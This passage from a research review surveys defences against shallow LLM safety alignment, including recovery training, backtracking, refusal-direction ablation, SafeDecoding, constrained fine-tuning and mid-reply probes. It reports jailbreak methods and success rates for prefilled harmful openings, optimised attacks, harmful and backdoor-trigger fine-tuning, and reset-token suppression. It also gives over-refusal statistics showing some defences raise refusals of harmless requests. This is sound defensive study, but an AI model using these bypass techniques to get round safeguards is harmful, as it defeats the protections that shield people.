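After this training, the rate of harmful replies fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the bad start was 5 tokens long, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it was 40 tokens long. The model also diverged more from the base model at later positions, and here the lower rate of harmful replies confirms that the change was towards safety.

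The model lost little of its usefulness. The win rate of its answers against those of an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its score went from 46.3% to 46.6% for general knowledge, from 25.5% to 25.2% for school mathematics, and from 11.7% to 11.5% for programming. None of these tests measures over-refusal, the side effect one would most expect from training a model to break off its answers.

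### How far the protection reaches

Qi and colleagues repeated the training with lower limits on k and tested each version on bad starts of up to 160 tokens. The table gives the share of harmful replies.

| Longest bad start in training | After 5 tokens | After 20 | After 40 | After 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
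| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Training on bad starts of at most 5 tokens protected the model well against 5-token starts but poorly against 40-token ones. A model that had learned a general rule to stop whenever an answer is harmful should have done well at 40 tokens too. The skill does carry over to longer bad starts, but it weakens as they get longer, so developers have to train on starts roughly as long as those they want to defend against. In this experiment, the win rate was only slightly lower for the version trained on the longest starts (49.5%) than for the one trained on the shortest (50.9%).

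Recovery examples also helped against attacks that were not in the training data. An optimised attack, which searches for an input that makes the model begin by agreeing, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% success on the AdvBench requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI, the benchmark used in the bad-start tests. When the researchers tried many sampling settings and kept the most harmful reply to each HEx-PHI request, the success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. An attack that disguises requests as programming tasks still succeeded 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%.

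The optimised attack succeeded more often than it should have if it only spoiled the opening of the reply. On HEx-PHI, the retrained model gave a harmful reply after at most 4.5% of bad starts of up to 40 tokens, so an attack that only caused a bad start should have succeeded at most about that often, but the optimised attack succeeded four times as often. A likely reason is that the model still reads the attacking input throughout the reply, so the input can weaken refusal at later positions as well as at the first.

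The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the one for the optimised attack averages its three best runs out of ten. But the model had its safety-focused system prompt in that test, which should have helped the defence, and had no system prompt in the bad-start test.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that further training could still undo the safeguard. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers, the model with recovery training gave harmful replies to 55.2% of requests, compared with 88.9% for the original model. Fine-tuning on a harmless task, summarising conversations, raised the original model's rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the model with recovery training ended at 2.1%. A company that adapts the model for ordinary work is therefore less likely to damage its safeguards by accident, but someone who sets out to remove them still can.

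These results all came from retraining a finished model, because Llama-2's original safety data are not public. Qi and colleagues regard retraining as second best, and including recovery examples from the beginning might work better.

### Discarding the bad start

A model that recovers in this way leaves its harmful opening in the reply. Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) gave models a way to withdraw it, called backtracking. They added a reset token to the vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the software sends the user only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's input, so the model can still use it when writing its second attempt.

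Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to follow part of an unsafe answer with the reset token and a safe reply. A separate classifier chooses where to cut the answer, so that the part the model is given is already recognisably unsafe. Direct preference optimisation then teaches the model when to reset. In some training pairs, the model is taught to prefer an unsafe start followed by a reset and a safe reply over the complete unsafe answer. In others, it is taught to prefer an uninterrupted safe reply over one that starts safely, resets and turns unsafe.

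Llama-3 reset in only 0.2% of its replies to the safety tests after the first stage alone, and in 49.9% after the second. Qi and colleagues needed no second stage, but they started from a model that already refused well, while Zhang and colleagues started from base models.

On 1,033 harmful requests, the backtracking version of Llama-3 gave harmful replies 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a version trained on the same data without resets. For a smaller Gemma-2 model, the figures were 6.1% and 10.8%. When the reply already had a bad start, Llama-3's rate fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. Llama-3's score for conversational helpfulness rose slightly, while Gemma-2's fell slightly.

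In the safety tests, the model reset in half of all replies, although only about one in twenty would have been harmful, so it often discarded a harmless start. Resetting delayed the first readable word by about a second, and the system produced 12% less usable text. The models almost never reset on other requests. Making the reset token slightly less likely recovered most of the lost speed with little loss of safety.

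Zhang and colleagues describe resetting as a classifier inside the model that checks the reply at every token. To defeat it, an attacker has to prevent a reset at every position, not just the first. The researchers tested this with an adaptive attack that used up to an hour of computing per request to search for an input that would both produce a harmful reply and suppress resets. It succeeded 21.0% of the time against the backtracking Llama-3 and 73.0% against the comparison model. An optimised attack that was not designed to suppress resets did nearly as well, at 16.5% and 62.5%.

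An attack that rewrites requests in fluent prose did better than either. It succeeded 37.0% of the time against the backtracking Llama-3, even though the model reset in 84.5% of its replies. Only 15.5% of replies contained no reset, so in at least 21.5% of all replies the model must have discarded its first attempt and then written a harmful reply from the same misleading request, with the same weights.

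Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider could send a fixed refusal whenever the model resets. This would have held the attack's success rate to 15.5%, because a fixed refusal does not depend on the model's second attempt. But the provider must control the software, since someone who runs the weights can read the deleted text or suppress the reset token. The researchers' tests assumed that attackers could not interfere with that token, and even under this assumption they conclude that none of their models is close to adequately robust.

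Starting again is also wasteful if only one sentence in several pages is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets a model return to any earlier point in its reply. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the procedure. The model outputs the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, then continues from the point before the deleted text. The researchers first train it on safe answers into which they have inserted harmful passages. They then use reinforcement learning to reward it for correcting its own errors, with a second model as the judge.

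When harmful text appeared partway through a reply, this training cut Llama-3's rate of harmful replies from 81% to 3%. The first stage alone cut it to 5%, and for the smallest Llama model the first stage alone did slightly better than both stages together. Most of the protection on this test therefore came from the first stage's examples. The quality of the examples also affected how the model compared with an ordinary chat model. A model trained on the new examples won 49.4% of comparisons, while one trained on the kind of data that *Backtracking for Safety* used won only 28.2%.

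### Refusing without the refusal direction

Recovery examples leave a model dependent on its refusal direction, the pattern of activations whose removal stopped most refusals. The training that Xie and colleagues used to reduce this dependence, called DeepRefusal (2025), removes the direction at random while the model practises refusing. They calculate the direction once, before training, as a vector r̂ of length 1. Where the method intervenes, it replaces the activations h with

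h′ = h − r̂(r̂ · h),

which deletes the part of h that lies along r̂ and leaves the rest alone. Each layer of the network has a probability p of selection, and within a selected layer each token position has a probability p of losing the direction. With p at 0.5, this affects about a quarter of all combinations of layer and position. The target is still a refusal, so training has to build one from whatever remains. Xie and colleagues combine this with recovery examples that contain 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

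The result depends heavily on p. With p at 0.3, Llama-3 still gave harmful replies to 73.5% of requests after the direction was removed, almost as many as with recovery examples alone. With p at 0.5, it gave harmful replies to 3.3% in the same series of tests and 0.2% in the main one. Training seems to build another way to refuse only if the direction is missing often enough. Removing directions that the researchers had calculated by other methods also had almost no effect, so the refusals had not moved to another known direction.

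Llama-3 refused more harmless requests as p rose. Out of 200, it refused 20.0% with p at 0, 28.5% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1. Its conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, more than with recovery examples alone, though its general knowledge was almost unchanged. Llama-2 and Mistral, however, refused fewer harmless requests with DeepRefusal than with recovery examples alone.

The benefits varied between models. The attack that disguises requests as programming tasks succeeded against Llama-3 87.1% of the time before any of this training, 46.7% after training on recovery examples and 0.2% after DeepRefusal. Against Mistral, it still succeeded 73.5% of the time after DeepRefusal.

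These experiments also complicate the earlier result for the optimised attack. Recovery examples reduced its success from 34% to 20% on Llama-2 and from 46% to 2% on Gemma, but on Llama-3 its success rose from 24% to 50%. Training Llama-3 on ordinary refusals from the same data instead raised it to 62%. The retraining itself apparently weakened Llama-3, and the recovery examples made up for only part of the damage. Each test used only 100 requests, so small differences mean little, but the doubling on Llama-3 is hard to dismiss as chance. Developers who add recovery examples to a well-trained model should therefore check that the extra training has not made other attacks easier.

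### Training on the worst continuation

Lyu and colleagues object that a reply can go wrong at any position, so teaching a model to recover near the start does not protect the rest. Their remedy borrows from adversarial training, in which developers look for the cases a model currently handles worst and train it on those. For each request they construct 32 replies that turn harmful at different points, and give each a score:

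Φ = (1/n) log P(harmful continuation) − (1/m) log P(refusal).

Here n and m are the numbers of tokens in the two continuations, and the refusal is whichever of four stock openings is most likely under the model. A high score means the model is much more likely to continue the harmful reply than to return to refusing. Suppose one reply gives −0.5 for the harmful continuation and −2.0 for the refusal, and another gives −1.5 and −1.0. Their scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so training uses the first. The choice is repeated as the weights change, so training stays on the model's current weak points.

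In the comparison with recovery examples, both methods used 50 tokens of harmful text in training. The table shows the share of harmful replies when the harmful text came at the start of a reply or partway through a refusal.

| Harmful text in the test | Llama-2, recovery examples | Llama-2, worst continuations | Gemma-2, recovery examples | Gemma-2, worst continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens at the start | 3.8% | 6.5% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
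| 100 tokens at the start | 20.9% | 21.2% | 22.6% | 29.2% |
| 25 tokens partway through | 18.4% | 2.7% | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| 100 tokens partway through | 34.3% | 5.9% | 24.8% | 6.6% |

The results support the objection. Recovery examples worked worse when the harmful text came partway through a refusal than when it came at the start, even though one might expect a model that has already been refusing to return to refusal more easily. The model had apparently learned to deal with harmful openings rather than with harmful text in general. Training on the worst continuations corrected this, but on Gemma-2 it gave less protection at the start than recovery examples did. On Llama-3.1, it was about as good as recovery examples for short bad starts and better for long ones.

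Neither method performed at its best in this test. Qi and colleagues had varied the length of the bad start up to 100 tokens, and their model gave harmful replies only 4.5% of the time after a bad start of 80 tokens. A natural next step would be to vary both the length and the position of the harmful text.

The scoring was also crude. Lyu and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if no stock refusal phrase appeared in its next 50 tokens, so a reply that apologised and then complied would have counted as harmless. They mixed in harmless instructions to protect the model's usefulness, but did not report usefulness or over-refusal. On a different benchmark with its own scoring, an optimised attack succeeded on 34.5% of requests against the original Llama-2 and 2.5% after the training. This comparison does not show whether recovery examples would have done as well.

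### New layers, or one judgement at more positions?

When a reply starts badly, whether by chance or because someone has placed text in it, the retrained token positions work much like a second layer of defence and stop most of the harmful answers that get past the first.

Recovery training covered bad starts of every length up to 100 tokens. If the model had even a modest, independent chance of stopping at each token position, it would cut off nearly every harmful answer. Yet 2.8% to 4.5% of the short bad starts led to a harmful reply, so the positions do not work like hundreds of separate layers of defence. Some answers apparently get past one position after another, much as some inputs make most independently written versions of a program fail.

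Repeated sampling from the backtracking Llama-3 supports the same conclusion. With random sampling, the model gave a harmful reply 2.8% of the time. If ten attempts at each request failed independently, about 25% of requests would get at least one harmful reply. The measured figure was 16%, because the failures were concentrated on certain requests. Compared with independent failures, this means fewer requests ever get a harmful reply, but a second attempt is less likely to correct a harmful first one.

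The dependence between positions is greatest when something affects what they share. With recovery examples alone, Llama-3 still complied with most harmful requests after its refusal direction was removed, as did Llama-2 after fine-tuning on harmful answers. An attacking input also affects every position, but less strongly. In all three cases, later positions repeat a judgement that has already failed. Deeper training reduces the risk from a bad opening, but it cannot reduce the total risk below the rate at which that judgement fails.

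Recovery training therefore extends one safeguard over more token positions rather than adding new safeguards. DeepRefusal comes closer to redundancy, since the trained model can refuse with or without its usual refusal direction. But the same weights produce both kinds of refusal, and Xie and colleagues did not test whether refusal without that direction would survive fine-tuning on harmful answers.

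## Protecting the opening: limits on fine-tuning and a written decision before the reply

Some researchers focus on protecting the opening of a reply. If the first few tokens decide whether a reply is harmful, developers can concentrate their safeguards there and make bad openings rarer, instead of training the model to recover from them. Engineers similarly make a reactor's steel vessel exceptionally strong when no later level of defence can back it up.

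In ordinary use, making bad openings rarer can lower the rate of harmful replies as much as improving recovery from them does. But it does not help once someone has forced a bad opening, so this approach suits services where outsiders cannot write the start of the reply.

### Changing the odds of the first tokens

An early method of this kind, *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), works while the model is generating. The paper examined the probabilities that Vicuna, an open chat model, assigned to possible first tokens when under attack. "Sure" was by far the most likely, but tokens that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", were still among the leading candidates. A defence could therefore encourage a refusal by raising the probability of those tokens.

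The researchers made a second copy of the model, which they called the expert, by fine-tuning it on refusals of 36 harmful requests. The model wrote these refusals itself, and GPT-4 filtered out the failures. During generation, both copies compute probabilities for the next token. The software keeps the tokens that rank high on both lists, at least five of them, and gives each token v the score

S(v) = p(v) + α[p′(v) − p(v)],

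where p is the original model's probability and p′ the expert's. It then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. With α at 1 the score is simply the expert's probability. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which exaggerates the difference between the two.

Suppose that under attack the original model assigns "Sure" a probability of 70% and "Sorry" 5%, while the expert assigns them 50% and 25%. "Sure" then scores 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, and "Sorry" scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65. The refusal scores higher, even though both copies gave "Sure" the higher probability. For a harmless request, the two copies assign similar probabilities, so the bracketed difference is close to zero and the reply hardly changes.

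Xu and colleagues applied this only to the first two tokens. Running both copies throughout the reply would have been slower, and they expected it to make the model too cautious. Six kinds of attack succeeded against Vicuna between 40% and 100% of the time without the defence, and none succeeded more than 9% of the time with it. The highest rate against Llama-2 fell from 32% to 4%. Conversation scores fell by 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama-2, and generation took 7% longer for Vicuna and 3% longer for Llama-2.

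These attack success rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases, so a reply that refused and then complied counted as harmless. Xu and colleagues found this in 31 of 250 responses, or 12%, which they call rare. GPT-4's harmfulness ratings for Vicuna also fell close to the minimum, so the phrase search does not account for the whole improvement. But those 31 responses had the right first two tokens and went wrong later, where this method does not intervene.

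The expert also shares nearly all its weights with the original. An input that misled both copies equally would leave the bracketed term near zero, so the defence would have nothing to amplify. Xu and colleagues expected attackers to adapt to the method and suggested randomly varying α and the number of protected tokens.

### Keeping a refusal that chance would lose

A model that would normally refuse can also open with agreement by chance, and this becomes more likely when users raise the temperature, T, to get more varied text. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and with agreement 2% of the time at a temperature of 1, it opens with agreement 12.5% of the time at a temperature of 2.

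*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a short trial run. The model first writes up to three tokens, always choosing the most likely one. If they stop matching any known refusal opening, the software discards them and generates the reply at the high temperature as usual. If they still match, the model keeps choosing the most likely token until the refusal is complete, and the user then receives it.

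At a temperature of 2, seven recent open models still refused an average of 91.9% of the requests they refuse when they always take the most likely token. The trial run raised this to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for other requests. It makes a larger difference when someone tries repeatedly. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests it would normally refuse received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts without the trial run. With the trial run, the range was 1.5% to 11.9%.

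A trial of three tokens is enough because refusals begin so similarly. One Qwen model refused 91 harmful requests in a benchmark, and 87 of those refusals began with the same four words. Most of the refusals the method missed used unfamiliar wording, and only 4.3% opened as if to comply and declined later.

The method protects a refusal from being lost by chance, but not from an attack that persuades the model to comply. As Howard and colleagues point out, if the attack has already made compliance the model's most likely reply, the trial run produces no refusal to keep.

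*Beyond Token Positions* (2026) applies a few-token intervention to diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a reply in any order. The method acts only during the first eight steps and on the first eight positions, and it fixes in place at most two refusal tokens per reply. It is triggered when the combined probability of refusal tokens exceeds a threshold that 95% of harmless requests stay below. For one model, LLaDA, that threshold is only about 0.6%, so even a low probability of refusal tokens can trigger the method.

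In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) intervened on particular tokens instead of particular positions. They compared a safety-trained Qwen2.5 model with its base version and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most in refusals, including "I", "cannot" and the comma. They then added 5 to these tokens' scores at every position, which multiplies their odds against any other token by about 150. Attack success fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking all 50 tokens instead raised it to 41.5%, while the same changes to random tokens had little effect.

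Wang and colleagues conclude that the model depends strongly on these tokens and fails to find alternatives. The boosting result shows that the tokens are enough to produce safe replies, but the blocking result is weaker evidence that the model needs them. With all 50 blocked, 58.5% of the attacks still failed, compared with 66.5% before, so the model could usually refuse using different words. The experiment used only harmful requests, and a boost this large would probably make the model refuse many harmless ones.

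### Holding the opening in place during fine-tuning

Interventions during generation do not protect the weights. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, which can be harmful. When Qi and colleagues trained aligned Llama-2 on 100 harmful answers, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. These updates changed the model's output most at the first few positions of the reply, so the researchers tried to limit changes there while leaving the rest free to change.

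Let rₜ be the probability that the model in training gives to token t of an example answer, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gives it. The ratio starts at 1 and grows as the model learns the token. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average of −log P over the tokens. The constrained version instead minimises the average over the examples of

Σ (2/βₜ) × ln(1 + rₜ^(−βₜ)),

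where the sum runs over the positions in the answer. Here βₜ is a penalty weight that the developer chooses for each position, and it has nothing to do with the β of the beta-factor model. Differentiating the loss shows how it works. At each position, training follows the ordinary gradient multiplied by

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ).

At the start of training every ratio is 1, so every multiplier is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model, its multiplier shrinks, and it shrinks faster when βₜ is larger. A very small βₜ gives ordinary fine-tuning, while a very large one keeps the model's predictions at that position close to those of the aligned model.

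Suppose the aligned model gives the second token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.1%. Training has to raise that probability 500-fold to reach 50%. The table shows how much of the ordinary gradient remains as the probability rises, with the penalty weights that Qi and colleagues chose.

| Position in the answer | βₜ | Multiplier after a 10-fold rise | Multiplier after a 500-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
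| First | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Second to fifth | 2 | 0.02 | 0.000008 |
| Sixth onwards | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

At the second position training almost stops once the token's probability reaches 1%, while positions after the fifth go on learning almost freely.

Qi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of harmful training data and on ordinary tasks. The table gives the share of harmful replies after training.

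| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
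| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

Both models still learned the ordinary tasks. Scores for summaries and database queries stayed within two points of those from ordinary fine-tuning. The largest shortfall was in school mathematics, where Llama-2's score rose from 25.5% to 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

To check whether the position of the penalty mattered, the researchers also applied the same weight at every position. With a weight of 0.1, fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers still raised the rate of harmful replies to 86.2%. With a weight of 2, the rate was 0.5%, but the model could no longer learn mathematics and scored 2.1%. A weight of 0.5 worked much better than either, with 7.2% harmful replies and a mathematics score of 34.8%. With the secret trigger, however, 24.3% of replies were harmful, more than twice the rate for the version that concentrated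 the penalty on the opening. Concentrating the penalty therefore helps, but by less than the results for the two extreme weights suggest.

The method is weak at the start of training because every multiplier starts at 1, whatever the penalty weight. The first updates are therefore as strong as in ordinary fine-tuning, and six ordinary updates are enough to undo the model's safety. Qi and colleagues therefore increased the size of the updates gradually over the first ten. Without this slow start, the rate after training on harmful answers was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. Without the penalty, the slow start did nothing against training on harmful answers, after which the rate was still 89.4%. It did help with other data, cutting the rate after the obedience examples from 79.5% to 44.8%, and after the conversation summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, nearly as low as with the penalty.

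Applying the penalty to a model that had already learned from recovery examples gave mixed results. The combination lowered the rate after fine-tuning on the obedience examples from 8.1% to 3.0%, but after fine-tuning on harmful answers the rate was 5.2%, slightly higher than with the penalty alone.

### Where a penalty on five positions falls short

The penalty works only if the company runs the training, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them with the ordinary loss. Customers of a fine-tuning service cannot choose the loss, but they do choose the examples, and later work has found weaknesses there.

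An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, point out that the penalty is weighted on the assumption that harmful material begins at the start of an answer. They found the method less reliable when the material appeared elsewhere, because the penalty gives later positions almost no protection. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reports an attack that used only harmless questions and still succeeded 92.11% of the time against Llama-2 with the penalty active. The penalty measures drift on the customer's own examples, and an aligned model already answers harmless questions helpfully. Training on such answers can therefore cause little measured drift while weakening refusals of other requests.

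Wang and colleagues address the first weakness by protecting selected tokens at every position. During fine-tuning, their method penalises changes in the probabilities of safety-related tokens and leaves other tokens largely free to change. The penalty is weighted more heavily for tokens whose probabilities rose most during safety training.

Shallow alignment limits this safeguard too, because copying the aligned model's predictions partway through a harmful answer would preserve very little safety. The researchers therefore combine those predictions with others that the aligned model makes without seeing the request, and vary the mixture from position to position. Protecting more positions still leaves the safeguard far from complete. When up to 10% of the training examples were harmful, attacks on four models succeeded between 5.75% and 9.27% of the time on one benchmark, and between 13.5%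 and 29.5% on another.

### Writing down a decision first

Reweighting and penalties are both meant to preserve an ordinary refusal. *ShallowDefend*, from researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Davis, replaces it with an explicit decision. The model first writes a short assessment of the user's intent and whether helping could cause harm, then writes COMPLY or REFUSE, and then writes the reply. The researchers accept that a short piece of text will determine the outcome, and they try to make that text as reliable as possible.

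They designed the method for harmful requests that an attacker spreads over several turns of a conversation, so that each message looks innocent. They started each training conversation from either a harmful or a harmless request, so they knew in advance which label was correct for its last turn. This allowed them to use reinforcement learning with a very simple reward:

R = 1 if the last decision has the correct label and a reply follows it; otherwise R = 0.

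No person or second model has to judge the reply. A reply must follow the decision, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by writing REFUSE and stopping. The researchers also limited the length of each turn, because with one limit for the whole conversation, the model had learned to write long replies to the easy early turns and leave no room for the last reply.

For each conversation, the model makes sixteen attempts, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all sixteen have the same label, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. A model that already chooses the right label 99% of the time would produce such a group for about 85% of conversations. Training on ordinary refusals similarly stops providing useful signal once the model nearly always refuses.

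The rule cannot check whether the reply agrees with the label. The researchers answer that their tests scored only the reply, so a model that wrote REFUSE and then helped would have done badly. They also trained a second version in which a separate model judged the last reply. This version could choose a third label, SAFE-REDIRECT, for replies that steer the user towards something harmless. The simple rule could not use that label, because a harmful conversation would then have two acceptable decisions.

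The researchers tested both versions on five sets of harmful conversations (3,738 in total) and on two tests of over-refusal, XSTest and XSB. In the table, "Instructions only" means the original model, prompted to write the assessment and the decision but not trained further.

| | Original | Instructions only | Trained with the rule | Trained with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: safe replies, average | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
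| Llama-3.1-8B: safe replies to human-written attacks | 38.0% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal, XSTest | 10.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal, XSB | 30.0% | 33.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B: safe replies, average | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-8B: safe replies to human-written attacks | 22.3% | 46.9% | 75.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-8B: over-refusal, XSTest | 7.2% | 14.8% | 26.4% | 16.8% |
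| Qwen3-8B: over-refusal, XSB | 15.6% | 37.9% | 56.8% | 42.6% |

Attacks written by skilled people still obtained a harmful reply from the rule-trained Llama 41.5% of the time, a weakness that the averages don't show because the model resisted more than 96% of attacks in each of the other four sets. Other training methods that used the same conversations also closed much of the gap, and the best of them averaged 86.3% on Llama and 85.7% on Qwen.

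Over-refusal roughly doubled on Llama. On Qwen it more than tripled with the rule and rose to between two and three times its original rate with a judge. These tests contain harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, so the rates would be lower in everyday use, but a model that refuses more than half of the requests in XSB would frustrate people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. Scores for general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics hardly changed, but the researchers measured them without the format that triggers the assessment and decision.

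### Does the written decision make the choice?

The researchers retrained Llama with parts of the format removed. Without the decision line, safety fell in every set of conversations, and the model did worse than the original against human-written attacks. Without the assessment, safety fell much less, and the main effect was more over-refusal. Committing to a label therefore contributed more to safety than the reasoning before it.

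The network may still settle on a label before it writes anything. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state at the last token of the request. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would not, the classifier ranked the first higher more than 99% of the time in all seven models. Ri and colleagues found a similar early signal in models that reason before they reply. If the same is true of ShallowDefend, the label reflects a judgement the network has already made. An attack that corrupts that judgement would then produce the wrong label, however closely the reply follows the label.

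To test whether the label at least controls the reply, the researchers took 104 harmful conversations, replaced the model's assessment and decision with their own, and let the model write the rest. When they imposed REFUSE, the instructions-only models gave a safe reply every time. A base Llama-2 model also replies safely after a refusal prefix, almost always.

Forcing the label to be COMPLY made the instructions-only models mostly unsafe, as one would expect if their safety depended on the label alone. The trained models stayed far safer, and the rule-trained Llama was about as safe as when it chose the label itself. The rule had never rewarded a safe reply after COMPLY, but training had reinforced whole outputs in which a refusal followed REFUSE, and the tendency to refuse apparently spread to replies that followed the wrong label.

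The experiment probably overstates how well this would work as a second layer behind the first. The researchers imposed the wrong label on conversations that the model would nearly always have judged correctly. When a model wrongly chooses COMPLY itself, something in the conversation has usually misled it, and it reads the same conversation while writing the reply. Both layers are then likely to fail together, as two programs do when an input is hard for both. The 104 conversations also came from a type of attack that the researchers had used in training. They did not repeat the experiment with the human-written attacks, which caused the most failures.

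Another test fixed the written decision as REFUSE and then added the first tokens of a harmful answer. A handful of these tokens removed most of the safety of models that had only been given instructions. The trained Llama resisted short additions well and weakened gradually as they grew longer. Training made Qwen only slightly more resistant, and with longer additions it was no safer than before training. Most of Qwen's protection was in the decision itself.

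The trained models almost never switched from REFUSE to COMPLY because of random sampling alone. The researchers tested this by generating twelve replies to each of 104 direct harmful requests with different sampling settings. The instructions-only Llama occasionally made that switch, and about two thirds of those replies were harmful.

*ShallowDefend* argues that spreading the effect of training over the assessment and decision removes the single point of attack that a refusal prefix creates. Its experiments only partly support this. On Llama, the reply often stayed safe even when the decision was overwritten, but on Qwen, a correct decision gave little protection once harmful text followed it. The paper also calls the decision a causal control point. If it is one, it needs a backup or very strong evidence that it will not fail.

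That evidence covers only some kinds of attacker. The researchers assume that an attacker can write only the user's messages, not any of the model's output, which is reasonable for a company that runs the model on its own servers. But they measured the 90.4% and 93.4% against fixed scripts, in which the next message was the same whether the model had refused or helped. A live attacker could change course after each refusal and keep searching for a conversation that ends in COMPLY. The researchers leave such adaptive attackers as an open problem.

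## Repeating the safety check during generation

ShallowDefend decides once, before the reply, so it cannot respond to anything the model writes afterwards. Other methods repeat a safety check while the model is writing and stop the reply if they find harm. If each check could catch what the earlier ones missed, a long reply would have many layers of defence.

### Putting the assistant's header back

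Special markers in a chat model's input show where each turn begins. Those that open the model's own turn are called the assistant header, and most refusals in safety training come straight after it. Zhang and colleagues measured how newer models stop refusing after a harmful opening. They also found that the header carries a strong safety signal wherever it appears. Their method, Any-Depth Alignment (October 2025), inserts the header again partway through a reply.

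To measure the signal, the researchers took 22,000 harmless and 11,000 harmful answers, cut each to 500 tokens and temporarily inserted the header every 25 tokens. Each time, they recorded the network's activations on a header token, then trained a linear classifier on these to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on answers held back from training. A classifier that used activations on the answer's last token did worse in every model. The header's activations for harmful and harmless cases overlapped right after the request but became easier to separate as the answer grew. The early overlap may be why disguised requests can get past safety training that mainly affects a model's first few tokens.

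The method has two variants. The first, rethinking, requires no training. The software pauses the reply at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the conversation with the header added. The model then writes up to 20 tokens in the copy as if it were starting a new reply. If these tokens contain a refusal, the original reply stops and the user receives the refusal. Otherwise the software discards the copy and the original reply continues.

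The other variant, the linear probe, uses the classifier and doesn't ask the model to write anything. It computes

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the list of activations on one header token, and w and b are numbers learned from the labelled answers. If the probe classifies the text as harmful, the software stops the reply. The model's own weights stay the same.

### How well the two variants work

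Zhang and colleagues tested nine open models, from a two-billion-parameter Gemma to gpt-oss-120b, on replies that already contained up to 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer. The probe stopped nearly all of these replies at every length. The success of rethinking varied more between models. For a nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 given 500 harmful tokens, the refusal rate on AdvBench was 0.4% without a check, 58.1% with recovery training, 90.8% with rethinking and 100% with the probe.

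Outsiders cannot read Claude Sonnet 4's activations, so rethinking was the only method the researchers could test on it. They used an extra assistant turn in place of the header. Long harmful openings had cut the model's refusal rate to 15% or less, and rethinking raised it to at least 90%.

They also tried four attacks made through the request, on 50 requests from AdvBench, with a safety check every 25 tokens. The table gives the attacks' average success rate.

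| Model | No check | Rethinking | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

Recovery training had lowered Gemma-2's rate only to 62.5%. On another benchmark, JailbreakBench, the probe let through between 3.5% and 8.0%, so the paper's headline figure of under 3% does not hold on every benchmark.

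The variants differ greatly on Ministral. With rethinking, 60% of the attacks succeeded, even though the probe could detect harm in almost all of the replies. In most of these failures, therefore, the network had already represented the harm, but the model still did not refuse when given another chance. The probe avoids this problem because it can stop the reply whether or not the model would refuse.

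The probe could have learned to recognise one model's style as well as harm, because its harmful training answers came from a GPT model whose safeguards the researchers had removed, while its harmless ones came from elsewhere. The harmful openings in the tests came from the same GPT model, which weakens those tests as evidence. Recognising that model's style cannot explain the results in the table, because the attacked models wrote the replies used there.

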